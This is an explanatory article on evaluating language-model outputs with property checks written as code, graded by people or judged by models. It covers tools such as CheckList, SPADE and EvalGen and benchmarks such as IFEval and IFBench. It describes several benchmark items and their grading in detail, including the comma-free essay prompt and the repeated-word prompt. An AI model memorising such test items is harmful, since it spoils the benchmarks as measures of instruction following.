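# Grading language model outputs against stated properties: checks by code, by people and by models

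## Why some outputs are graded against properties instead of reference answers

Many of the tasks people give language models have no single right answer. A summary, an apology or a shortened email can take thousands of acceptable forms. Developers still need to know whether their system does these tasks well, and whether the latest change made it better or worse. One common method is to list properties, which are features that any acceptable output must have, and check each output for them. A shortened email, for instance, must be shorter than the draft and keep every important fact. A property check takes an output, usually together with its input, and returns a verdict on one property. The grader that gives the verdict can be code, a person or another language model. The older method is to write a reference answer in advance and score outputs by how similar they are to it.

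### One request, many good replies

Scoring an output by how many words it shares with a reference answer can put a wrong output far above a right one. In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2023) gave an email assistant that ran on ChatGPT the instruction "politely decline" for an email asking for a meeting next week. The assistant wrote, "I'm sorry, but I'm not available next week. Let's catch up later!" If this were the reference answer, the reply "Thank you for the invitation, but I'll have to pass this time" would score very low because it shares only the word "but" with the reference, though it declines just as well. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I'm only available next week" would score much higher because it differs from the reference's first sentence by one word, even though it offers the week the sender asked for.

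Researchers who built chatbots ran into this problem a decade ago. They had borrowed BLEU from machine translation, a score that counts the short runs of words an output shares with a reference and marks down outputs that are too brief. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) gave an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines, while the chatbot's reply agrees and mentions a film. Both are sensible, but the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. They also compared BLEU and similar scores with human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no score correlated with the ratings more than chance could explain. The ratings from two random halves of the human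 judges correlated at about 0.95.

An obvious fix is to write more references. For *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) paid people to write four extra replies for each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday dialogues, then scored each output against the closest reference. In one dialogue, a diner asks for the check, and a system promised to bring it straight away. Human raters gave that reply the top mark of 5. Its BLEU score was 0.03 against the original reference, in which the waiter asks how everything was, and 0.33 against the enlarged set. Across all the rated replies, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

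That is a real gain, but the score is still poor. The benefit levelled off at four to eight references, and Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that that many references cover the possible replies well enough. With a correlation of 0.21, it seems at least as likely that counting words had reached its limit. *USR* (2020), which proposed a reference-free way to score dialogue, called full coverage of the possible replies infeasible. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) makes the same objection for open-ended tasks in general.

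Text matching goes wrong even where one right answer exists. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, collected answers from 36 models on 15 tasks and extracted and compared them by fixed patterns, as many benchmarks do. On questions whose answer stands in a given passage, this method put models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families 12 to 31 percentage points below their real accuracy. Many of the rejected answers were simply too wordy to match. (The measure of real accuracy was itself a model grader, with which human annotators agreed 97.5% of the time.)

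Reference answers can still help a grader. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked 11 open models, all weaker than GPT-4o, to pick the better of two outputs. When the models were given a GPT-4o answer and told how to use it as an example of a good response, they agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% without it. When they were simply told to pick the output more like the reference, they agreed 77.7% of the time. A grader that can read benefits from seeing a good answer, and the harm comes from treating that answer's wording as the standard.

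### Functional correctness, and how far it carries over to prose

The same problem is worse for generated code, but programmers have a good solution to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, to measure Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Each problem gives a function's name and a description, and the model writes the rest. In one, the model has to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A correct program might use a loop or a single expression, with any variable names, and comparing answers with one reference program would reject most of the correct ones.

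So the researchers ran the programs. Each problem came with unit tests, 7.7 on average, that call the function with a chosen input and check what it returns. A program is functionally correct if it passes the tests, whatever its text. As a cross-check, the researchers also computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs against reference solutions. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so much that a higher score did not reliably indicate working code.

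Prose can be graded similarly, by checking what the text does. A reply to the meeting request is acceptable if it declines and is polite. A stricter list might also require that the reply give no reason the user did not supply. The assistant's reply would fail that check because its reason involves the user's calendar, which was not in the instruction.

The analogy with unit tests is weak in two places. A unit test contains a right answer, the value the function must return for a particular input, and leaves only the program's text open, but a check for politeness has no such value to compare with. Anyone who runs the same test on the same program should also get the same result, whereas a verdict on politeness is an interpretation. "Let's catch up later!" may strike a colleague as friendly and a client as offhand, and neither is mistaken. For this reason, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025),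 in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, would treat the two sorts of requirement differently: a rule that output must follow a given data format allows no violation in any run, while "the response should be polite" could count as met if most runs meet it.

Running a program against tests catches only the errors those tests cover. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many tests to HumanEval, and the rate at which models solved problems on the first attempt dropped by up to 19.3% because the original tests had let wrong programs through. A list of properties for an email has the same kind of gap, and probably a larger one, since it is harder to list everything that can spoil an email than everything that can break a small function.

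### Three ideas from testing

Software testers worked without reference answers long before language models. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for the programming language Haskell that does this through property-based testing. The programmer writes laws that a function must obey, and the tool tries each law on 100 random inputs and prints a counterexample if it finds one. For example, reversing a list twice must give back the original list, and the tester can check this without writing out the correct reversal of any list.

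The example also shows a limit, because a function that returns every list unchanged obeys the law too. Claessen and Hughes give two other laws that, together, only reversal satisfies, but sets of properties for prose are rarely that complete. They also warn about the choice of test inputs. In one run, a function for inserting a number into a sorted list passed all 100 tests, but 43 of those tests inserted it into an empty list.

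Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed metamorphic testing, in *Metamorphic Testing*, for programs whose individual outputs are hard to verify. The method checks a relation between several outputs instead. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a later review of the field, gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming an answer directly might require listing every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from A to B must be exactly as long as the one from B to A, so the tester can run the program both ways and compare the lengths. A difference proves there is a fault, but a match doesn't prove the program is correct, because it may have gone wrong in the same way twice.

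The same method works on instructions to a language model. Adding "please" or a typo should leave the content of the reply roughly the same, and "make it much more concise" should change the text more than "make it more concise".

The bridge between the two fields was CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried on several commercial systems, among them services that label a text as positive, neutral or negative. It has three types of test:

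- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. When the testers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known in outline. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but with Google's service the score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

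Only minimum functionality tests need labelled answers. But these systems all returned a label or a number, so a line of code could compare the results. Checking whether two emails have the same content is harder and requires a person or a model to read them.

### Code, models and people as graders

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts graders into three kinds. The guide is mainly about agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps, but the same three kinds work equally well for grading a single email.

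| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Matching text, running tests, inspecting a database afterwards | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Brittle when a valid output departs from the expected pattern; little nuance |
| Language model | Scoring against a rubric (a set of criteria with scoring instructions), comparing two outputs, polling several models | Flexible, scalable, copes with nuance and open-ended tasks | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
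| Person | Expert review, crowd ratings, spot checks | "Gold standard" quality; matches the judgement of expert users | Slow and expensive; often needs experts who are hard to find in numbers |

Human graders often disagree with one another, so calling their judgments the "gold standard" overstates their reliability. The advice accompanying the list is to use code where possible, models where code is inadequate, and people sparingly, to validate the other two methods.

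Most tasks need a mixture of checks. In one of the guide's examples, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks whether the refund went through and the conversation stayed within ten turns, and a model grades the transcript for empathy. The developer then either requires the output to pass every grader or sets a threshold for the weighted total. For the meeting reply, code can measure the length and catch a leftover "[Name]", but a model or a person has to judge whether the reply declines politely.

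Anthropic also recommends using a separate model grader for each quality and letting each grader answer "Unknown" when there is too little evidence. It defines a good task as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Many requests for politeness would not meet that standard until someone had defined politeness for that case.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can fail an acceptable output, which is a false failure, or pass an unacceptable one, which is a missed failure. The wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests were missed failures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark named CORE-Bench, partly because of false failures such as rejecting "96.12" when the grading expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the grading and some unclear tasks were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive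 set-up, so rigid grading explains only part of the gap. The same model was also marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did.

An example shows how to measure both errors. Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies, careful readers find 20 unacceptable, and a check fails 18.

| | Check fails it | Check passes it | Total |
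|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reply | 15 | 5 (missed failures) | 20 |
| Acceptable reply | 3 (false failures) | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Precision is the share of failed outputs that really are unacceptable, here 15 of 18, or 83%. Coverage, also called sensitivity, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the check fails, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Making a check stricter usually raises coverage but lowers precision.

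A check's precision depends on the assistant as well as on the check itself. Suppose the assistant improves until only 4 replies in 100 are unacceptable, while the check's error rates stay the same. The check will catch 3 of the 4 unacceptable replies and wrongly fail between 3 and 4 of the 96 acceptable ones, so more than half of the replies it fails will be acceptable.

Ribeiro and Lundberg put precision first. They argue that because no set of tests is exhaustive, a missed failure only makes the testing a little less thorough, whereas a false alarm destroys trust in the check when it matters. Their argument suits a developer who is hunting for bugs and reads every failure. It is weaker when a check decides which emails go out to customers, because nobody looks at the emails that pass.

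Newer methods for writing criteria try to prevent false failures. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) lets a criterion name a pool of valid items, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient, and accepts any sufficient selection from it. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, applies an "inverse test" to check whether a response could reach the right answer by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, it drops the criterion or gives it less weight. A rule that every refusal must contain an apology would fail this test, because "Thank you for the invitation, but I'll have to pass this time" is polite without one.

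## Writing a property that can be checked

A grader cannot apply the instruction "Make it more concise" as it stands, because it doesn't specify how much shorter the text should be or what it must keep. Ribeiro and Lundberg turned the instruction into two properties for their email assistant: the new text is shorter than the draft, and it keeps all the important information. Code can check the first property by comparing the lengths. To check the second, they gave ChatGPT both texts and a yes-or-no question.

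### The email assistant

The assistant's user highlights a passage in an email, types an instruction and gets back a reply or edited text. To test it, Ribeiro and Lundberg had ChatGPT write 30 emails and took another 30 from the published emails of the energy company Enron. They also asked ChatGPT what people might want from such a tool. Among other things, it suggested offering ideas for answering an email, which was missing from their own list.

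The table gives the tests they ran. ChatGPT was the grader for everything except length.

| Instruction to the assistant | Property | Test emails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely decline | The response is a polite way of saying no | 60 | 53.3% |
| Shorten the draft without losing important information | The text is shorter | 60 | Close to zero |
| The same | All important information is still there | 60 | 8.3% |
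| The same | The same | New emails resembling the failures | 23.5% |
| Extract the action items | The list mentions watering the plants | 10, each containing that item | 40% |
| Extract the action items, in two wordings | Both lists have the same meaning | 60 | 16.7% |

Most of the failed refusals occurred because ChatGPT had not written a reply, not because it was impolite. A better prompt could correct this.

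The 8.3% for lost information is 5 of 60 emails. Ribeiro and Lundberg showed ChatGPT some of these failures, asked what they had in common and had it write 20 more emails of the same kind. The failure rate was higher on the new emails, which suggests a pattern that a developer could track down and fix. That higher rate doesn't estimate how often users would lose information, because the new emails were meant to be hard. Even the 8.3% is a loose estimate, because with only 60 emails the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 18%.

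The test for action items started from a known answer. ChatGPT paraphrased "Don't forget to water the plants" ten times and wrote an email around each version. The grader then had to look for only that item, and nobody had to list everything the email asked for. In 4 of the 10 cases, the assistant replied that there were no action items. The check detects when the known item is missing but not when the assistant lists things that aren't action items, so an assistant that copied out the whole email would pass.

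The last row is a metamorphic test. Changing "Extract any action items" to "List any action items in the email" should make no difference, but 10 of the 60 pairs of lists differed. The test shows that the assistant is inconsistent, but not which list is wrong.

These rates are for ChatGPT in 2023, but the method can be used on any model. The rates also depend on ChatGPT's grading of its own outputs. Ribeiro and Lundberg read examples and found the grading sound, but they did not measure its precision against human labels. They did try one simple test that suits any check. They changed the meaning of two good outputs, and the grader caught both.

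### Wording the question

The refusal test shows why each question should cover one property. A response can fail to be "a polite way of saying no" because it is missing, because it accepts the invitation or because it is rude. Three separate questions would have shown that the 53.3% came from missing replies, without anyone reading the failures. The style guide in *Rubricon* likewise requires each criterion to test one requirement, have an explicit pass condition and make sense on its own.

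Splitting a property into several checks can, however, raise the false failure rate, the share of acceptable outputs that get failed. If an output has to pass every check, each added check is another chance to fail a good one. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *SPADE* that the rate for a set of checks is at least that of its worst member and at most the sum of all the members' rates. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 3% of good outputs will together fail between 3% and 30% of them, and about 26% if their errors are independent.

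Some properties are useful only in pairs. An assistant can pass the length check by cutting every draft to one word, or the information check by returning the draft unchanged, but it has to do some real editing to pass both. Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that judging the two properties separately is also easier for a model than satisfying them together.

A developer can find the missing half of a pair of criteria by looking for bad outputs that pass. *Rubricon* automates this. One model writes deliberately poor responses that the current criteria might let through, a second model lists their defects, and the defects become new criteria. A later step deletes any criterion that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. Applied strictly, that step would delete "shorter than the draft", which is trivial to satisfy on its own but useful as half of a pair.

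Reversing a criterion also tests the grader. An output that passes "keeps all the important information" should fail "leaves out important information". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this test on 1,000 conversations about health, with responses from the open models Gemma and LLaMA. Every verdict should have flipped, because nothing else changed, but only 16.8% did with Gemma's responses and 32.2% with LLaMA's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so faulty reversals may explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. A developer can run the same test on a few dozen outputs before trusting a new criterion.

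The grader also needs to see whatever the property depends on. "I'm only available next week" declines a meeting this week and accepts one next week, so nobody can tell whether it is a refusal without the original email. Alternatively, the criterion can state the necessary facts. The grader in *Rubricon* sees only the response and one criterion, so the criterion would have to read something like "says that the meeting is on Tuesday at 3 p.m." Such a criterion is easy to apply, but every email needs its own. For an assistant that handles whatever users paste in, showing the grader both the email and the reply and asking a general question is more practical.

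### Finding properties in the prompt

A developer's prompt already contains some of the properties to check. SPADE, a tool from Shankar and colleagues, also uses earlier versions of the prompt, because developers tend to add an instruction after they see the model get something wrong. In one example, a prompt for recommending films goes through seven versions. The third adds a request to be concise, the fourth adds a limit of 100 words, and the seventh adds a ban on mentioning the user's race.

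GPT-4 turns each edit into criteria and then into short programs, some of which put a question to a model. It can write several checks for a vague criterion. "Check for conciseness" might become a limit of 3 sentences, a limit of 25 words, or a question to a model about whether the text is concise. The choice matters because a 90-word note would meet the developer's own limit but fail the 25-word check. Other checks did not test the criterion they were written for. To enforce "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote code that searched the output for phrases like "unrelated".

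A handful of edits could produce more than 50 checks, many of them near-duplicates. SPADE searches for the smallest set of checks that keeps coverage above a chosen minimum and the false failure rate below a chosen maximum, measuring both on outputs that the developer has labelled good or bad. A small sample may contain no output over 200 words, in which case a sound check for that limit catches nothing and appears useless. SPADE therefore penalises discarding a check that the remaining ones do not logically imply. On nine real applications, with about 75 labelled examples each, it selected 14% fewer checks than simpler methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate.

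SPADE needs outputs to work on, and *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) generates the inputs that produce them. GPT-5 extracts a description of valid inputs and a list of output rules from a prompt, then writes test inputs for each rule. It also writes the opposite of each rule and creates test inputs from those opposites. One of the paper's prompts asks for the part of speech of a word in a sentence. The opposite of "return one tag" led to a test using the word "play", which might lead a model to return two tags.

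On 22 prompts and four open models, these inputs led to more rule-breaking outputs than tests that GPT-5 wrote without extracting rules first. Inputs based on the opposite rules led to the most. Another model, o4-mini, decided which outputs broke the rules, so any that it wrongly failed would have made the tool look better. It also did not see the input, so it could tell that an answer was a single tag from the list but not whether the tag was right. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that this tests compliance, not correctness. A grader that does not see the input could not check whether a shortened email had kept the important information.

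The extracted rules are worth reading even if nobody runs the tests. On average, 89% of them had a basis in the prompt, and some of the rest revealed gaps in it. For instance, a prompt for sorting news articles left it unclear whether the answer could include an explanation, and GPT-5 added a rule forbidding one. The developer then has to decide whether they intended that. A prompt still won't contain properties that its writer hasn't thought of yet.

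### EvalGen

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, put a person into the process. Their tool, EvalGen, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The user edits, deletes or adds to them and chooses code or a model as the grader for each.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and drops those that crash.
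3. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that are probably bad and outputs that are probably good. It treats an output as probably bad if it fails checks that most other outputs pass.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the user's grades, as long as its false failure rate stays below a limit.

A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate check that fails the output drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down is harder to use because it does not show which criterion the output broke. If a user rejects an output for being too long, a perfect check for hashtags loses credit for passing it, and a faulty one gains credit for failing it by accident. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

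The score for agreement, which Shankar and colleagues call alignment, is the harmonic mean of coverage (C) and one minus the false failure rate (F):

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. A set of checks that fails everything scores 0 despite having perfect coverage, and a set that passes everything also scores 0.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks, with outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the first, the model wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Human graders found 49 of them bad, often because they were too long or repeated complaints from customer reviews. EvalGen's four checks had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39:

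2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66

SPADE chose nine checks with the same false failure rate but a coverage of 0.49, which gives a combined score of 0.54. One of them searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen asked a model whether the description was entirely positive. The second task was to summarise 84 conversations between doctors and patients without personal details. Both tools scored 0.48 on it, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five.

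The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them also graded the outputs, so the criteria probably suited the grades better than someone else's would have. But EvalGen had only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all the graded outputs. The result is decent evidence that a person should choose the criteria, at least on the product task.

### When a missed failure costs more

An alignment of 0.66 here means that the product checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. Their precision, the share of failed descriptions that were actually bad, was therefore about 64%. Ribeiro and Lundberg would reject these checks because they want a check to be right whenever it reports a failure.

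Their argument leaves out that wrongly passing a bad output can do more harm than wrongly failing a good one, as in the medical task. The checks for that task wrongly failed only about 6 of 57 good summaries, but they also passed about 18 of the 27 bad ones, and personal details were a common fault. If a summary with a patient's name reaches someone who should not see it, nobody can undo the disclosure, whereas a false failure only requires running the model once more.

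The choice depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false one. The check from the previous section missed 5 of 20 unacceptable replies and wrongly failed 3 of 80 acceptable ones. Suppose a stricter wording misses 1 and wrongly fails 12. It prevents 4 missed failures but adds 9 false ones, so it is better if a missed failure is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false one. That may not be true for a developer looking for bugs, but it almost certainly is for a privacy check on live output. Someone has to sample the outputs that passed to learn how many failures such a check misses.

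Shankar and colleagues warn that false failures in a live system cause needless reruns and delays. This matters for criteria such as tone or formatting, where a slip does little harm. One of their participants wanted a separate limit for each criterion, because some could fail occasionally and others "must absolutely pass". Separate limits seem better than putting precision first for every criterion.

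### Criteria drift

All nine participants had experience building products with language models, and each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. Their task used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

Participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. They were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria, which they needed for grading the outputs but could only work out by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift, and they saw two forms of it, both in the same five participants.

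People sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

The second form is more worrying because the participants may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage, and a check revised in that way will miss the fault it was written to find. It is also possible that "most" was all they had ever needed, and grading helped them see it. Grades can also differ from the grader's opinion. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

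People can mean different things by the same short criterion. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but two of them disagreed about what to do with a tweet containing #Nike. One did not want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the character "#". This was wrong for the first participant, and further grading could not help because every candidate check was based on the same reading of the rule. The first participant had worked out what the rule meant only after grading several outputs. An example in the criterion would have distinguished the two readings. The second participant's could have said "for #Nike, the output may include 'Nike' but not '#Nike'", and the first's could have said "for #Nike, the output may include neither 'Nike' nor '#Nike'".

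### Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep changing how judges understand a rule. Their study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour, cannot establish this claim, but later studies have tested parts of it.

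*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; final version published 2026) reports the most direct test. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people wrote criteria for tasks such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a pupil a hint. They first worked from the task alone, then read three model outputs and added or revised criteria. Five language models from 2024 did the same. In all three groups, the second round produced about as many criteria as the first.

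Some of the additions caught errors. When an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion against both. Other additions seem to have copied incidental features of the outputs. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading any outputs, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in mathematics. After one output opened by stating whether a cereal was a good choice, an expert made that a requirement.

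Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, where the criteria suit the outputs at hand and little else. They cannot separate the two because no group revised its criteria without seeing outputs, and some additions may have come from ten or fifteen more minutes of thought. The models' additions look most like overfitting, since they mostly described what the outputs already contained and did not address what was missing or wrong. One model added a criterion requiring an explanation of the glycemic index, a term a dietitian wanted left out.

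Another study suggests that people's overall ratings change more over time than the weight they give to each quality. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a set of research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds without the participants' knowledge. Their two ratings of its overall quality agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The weight they gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change measurably.

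Zhang and colleagues describe this as drifting standards, but their data do not support a claim that strong. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that individual ratings were inconsistent. They also supplied the eight qualities themselves, so the study cannot show whether people would have thought of new ones. Still, the study fits the EvalGen sessions fairly well. Someone may know from the start that accuracy matters more than tone but be unsure whether a particular reply is polite enough.

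Newer tools are designed for criteria that change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring rules from outputs by looking for what outputs with the same score share and what separates them from the rest. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares outputs during a model's training and adds criteria as new weaknesses appear. In *Rubricon*, one model writes a response that meets every current criterion, and a second model looks for what a good answer would still need. A second round of adding and deleting criteria brought the scores closer to those from expert-written rubrics.

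Changing the criteria makes it harder to tell whether a system has improved. If the assistant's emails score higher after the list is revised, the assistant may be better or the new list may be easier to satisfy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, recommends keeping broad properties such as factuality fixed and letting the detailed items change.

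Szymanski and colleagues advise experts to write their criteria before they see any output, so that what the model tends to produce does not set the standard, and to review outputs afterwards for errors and gaps. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The two suggestions are compatible if the developer keeps the first list and checks whether each later change fixes an oversight or lowers the standard to fit the model's outputs. Whenever the wording of a criterion changes, the developer needs to regrade the old outputs under the new version before comparing scores.

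## Checks written as code

A few lines of code can check some properties by counting, searching or parsing text. Dral and Samuylova, who created the open-source evaluation tool Evidently, list the usual ones: text length, required or banned words, patterns such as phone numbers, and valid JSON, a standard format for data that other programs read. Code can also compare JSON with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each must hold. A record that gives Alice's age as "twenty-five" is valid JSON but fails a schema that requires a whole number.

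Counting is the clearest case for using code because people easily miscount. Dral and Samuylova illustrate text length with a two-sentence message confirming a meeting. They give its length as 18 words and 102 characters, but it has 21 words and 110 characters. The developer still has to decide what counts as a word, since some programs treat "you'd" as one word and others as two.

### IFEval

The best-known collection of such checks is IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model graders, whose own errors would affect the scores. They therefore used only verifiable instructions, which a simple program can check with the same result every time, and left out instructions with no clear standard, such as "write with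 a funny tone". They chose 25 types that were easy to verify or common in practice, including a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas.

Combining instructions at random can produce an impossible request, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three instructions to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited every prompt by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

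One of these prompts quotes the saying "Coincidence is God's way of remaining anonymous" and asks for the model's thoughts on it, in more than 800 words and without commas. The benchmark stores the prompt with the names of two checks and the setting for the length check, which is "at least 801". Suppose a model writes 830 words, and the only comma is in its opening line, "Sure, here it is:". The grading then goes as follows:

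1. The length check counts 830 words and passes the response.
2. The punctuation check finds a comma and fails it.
3. The model has followed one of two instructions, so it scores 50% at the level of instructions. The prompt as a whole counts as a failure because both instructions had to pass.

This is strict scoring. For loose scoring, the program also tries seven altered versions of the response. It removes the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and counts an instruction as followed if any version passes. Without its opening line, the response has 826 words and no comma, so it passes both checks. That verdict is wrong, because the user asked for a response without commas and the opening line is part of the response.

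Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring to reduce false failures. In their example, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, an exact search fails the email because of the asterisks, though few users would object. They acknowledge that loose scoring also lets some bad responses through, and report both scores. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 47.0%. Loose scoring raised the results by about 2 to 4 points, but the scores don't show how many of the extra passes were deserved.

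### IFBench

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Some developers had generated training data from its list of instructions, so high scores might reflect practice on those 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) with IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts based on unpublished requests from real users. One prompt, in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, is a question about the world's smartest man, surrounded by corruption and greed. The answer must include "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times.

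Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, so the drop reflects difficulty too. One of their training experiments gives better evidence of narrow learning, because a model did worse on familiar instructions when the numbers in them fell outside the range it was trained on.

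Scores have risen a great deal since then. In late November 2026, the *IFBench Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The company asks each model 294 questions, five times each.

A model can rank near the top in general ability and still score well below the best models on IFBench. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability. Ai2 also wrote that IFBench had not saturated, meaning it still separated the best models, but five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation".

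Models do much worse when they have to meet these constraints within a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three IFBench constraints over conversations with four to ten user messages and checked whether the final reply met them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Models met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones, so forgetting was not the cause. Each constraint stayed about as hard to meet when others were added, but every extra one gave models another chance to fail. A developer who requires an output to pass a dozen format checks will probably see the same effect.

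### Valid outputs that code rejects

A check can fail a good output because its author did not foresee a harmless variation. One IFBench check, for a list with sub-bullets, fails any response that uses an asterisk for something other than a bullet, including for bold text. Xu and colleagues left that constraint out. Anthropic found a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A model can write a working script and still fail if the task doesn't name a file path but the tests look for the script at a particular one.

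In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured how often their own checks made such mistakes. After a pilot audit, they made the code ignore cosmetic details, such as capital letters in headings or the formatting marks around a block of JSON, which changed 8.0% of the verdicts. They then compared 19 checks with about 500 human labels, and 18 agreed every time. The check for at least two named sources agreed 80% of the time, probably because recognising a source takes some understanding. The audit also exposed a bug in the title-length check.

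That is a good result for code, but it is less conclusive than it looks because each check had only about 26 labels. A check could match all of them and still be wrong on as many as one output in ten.

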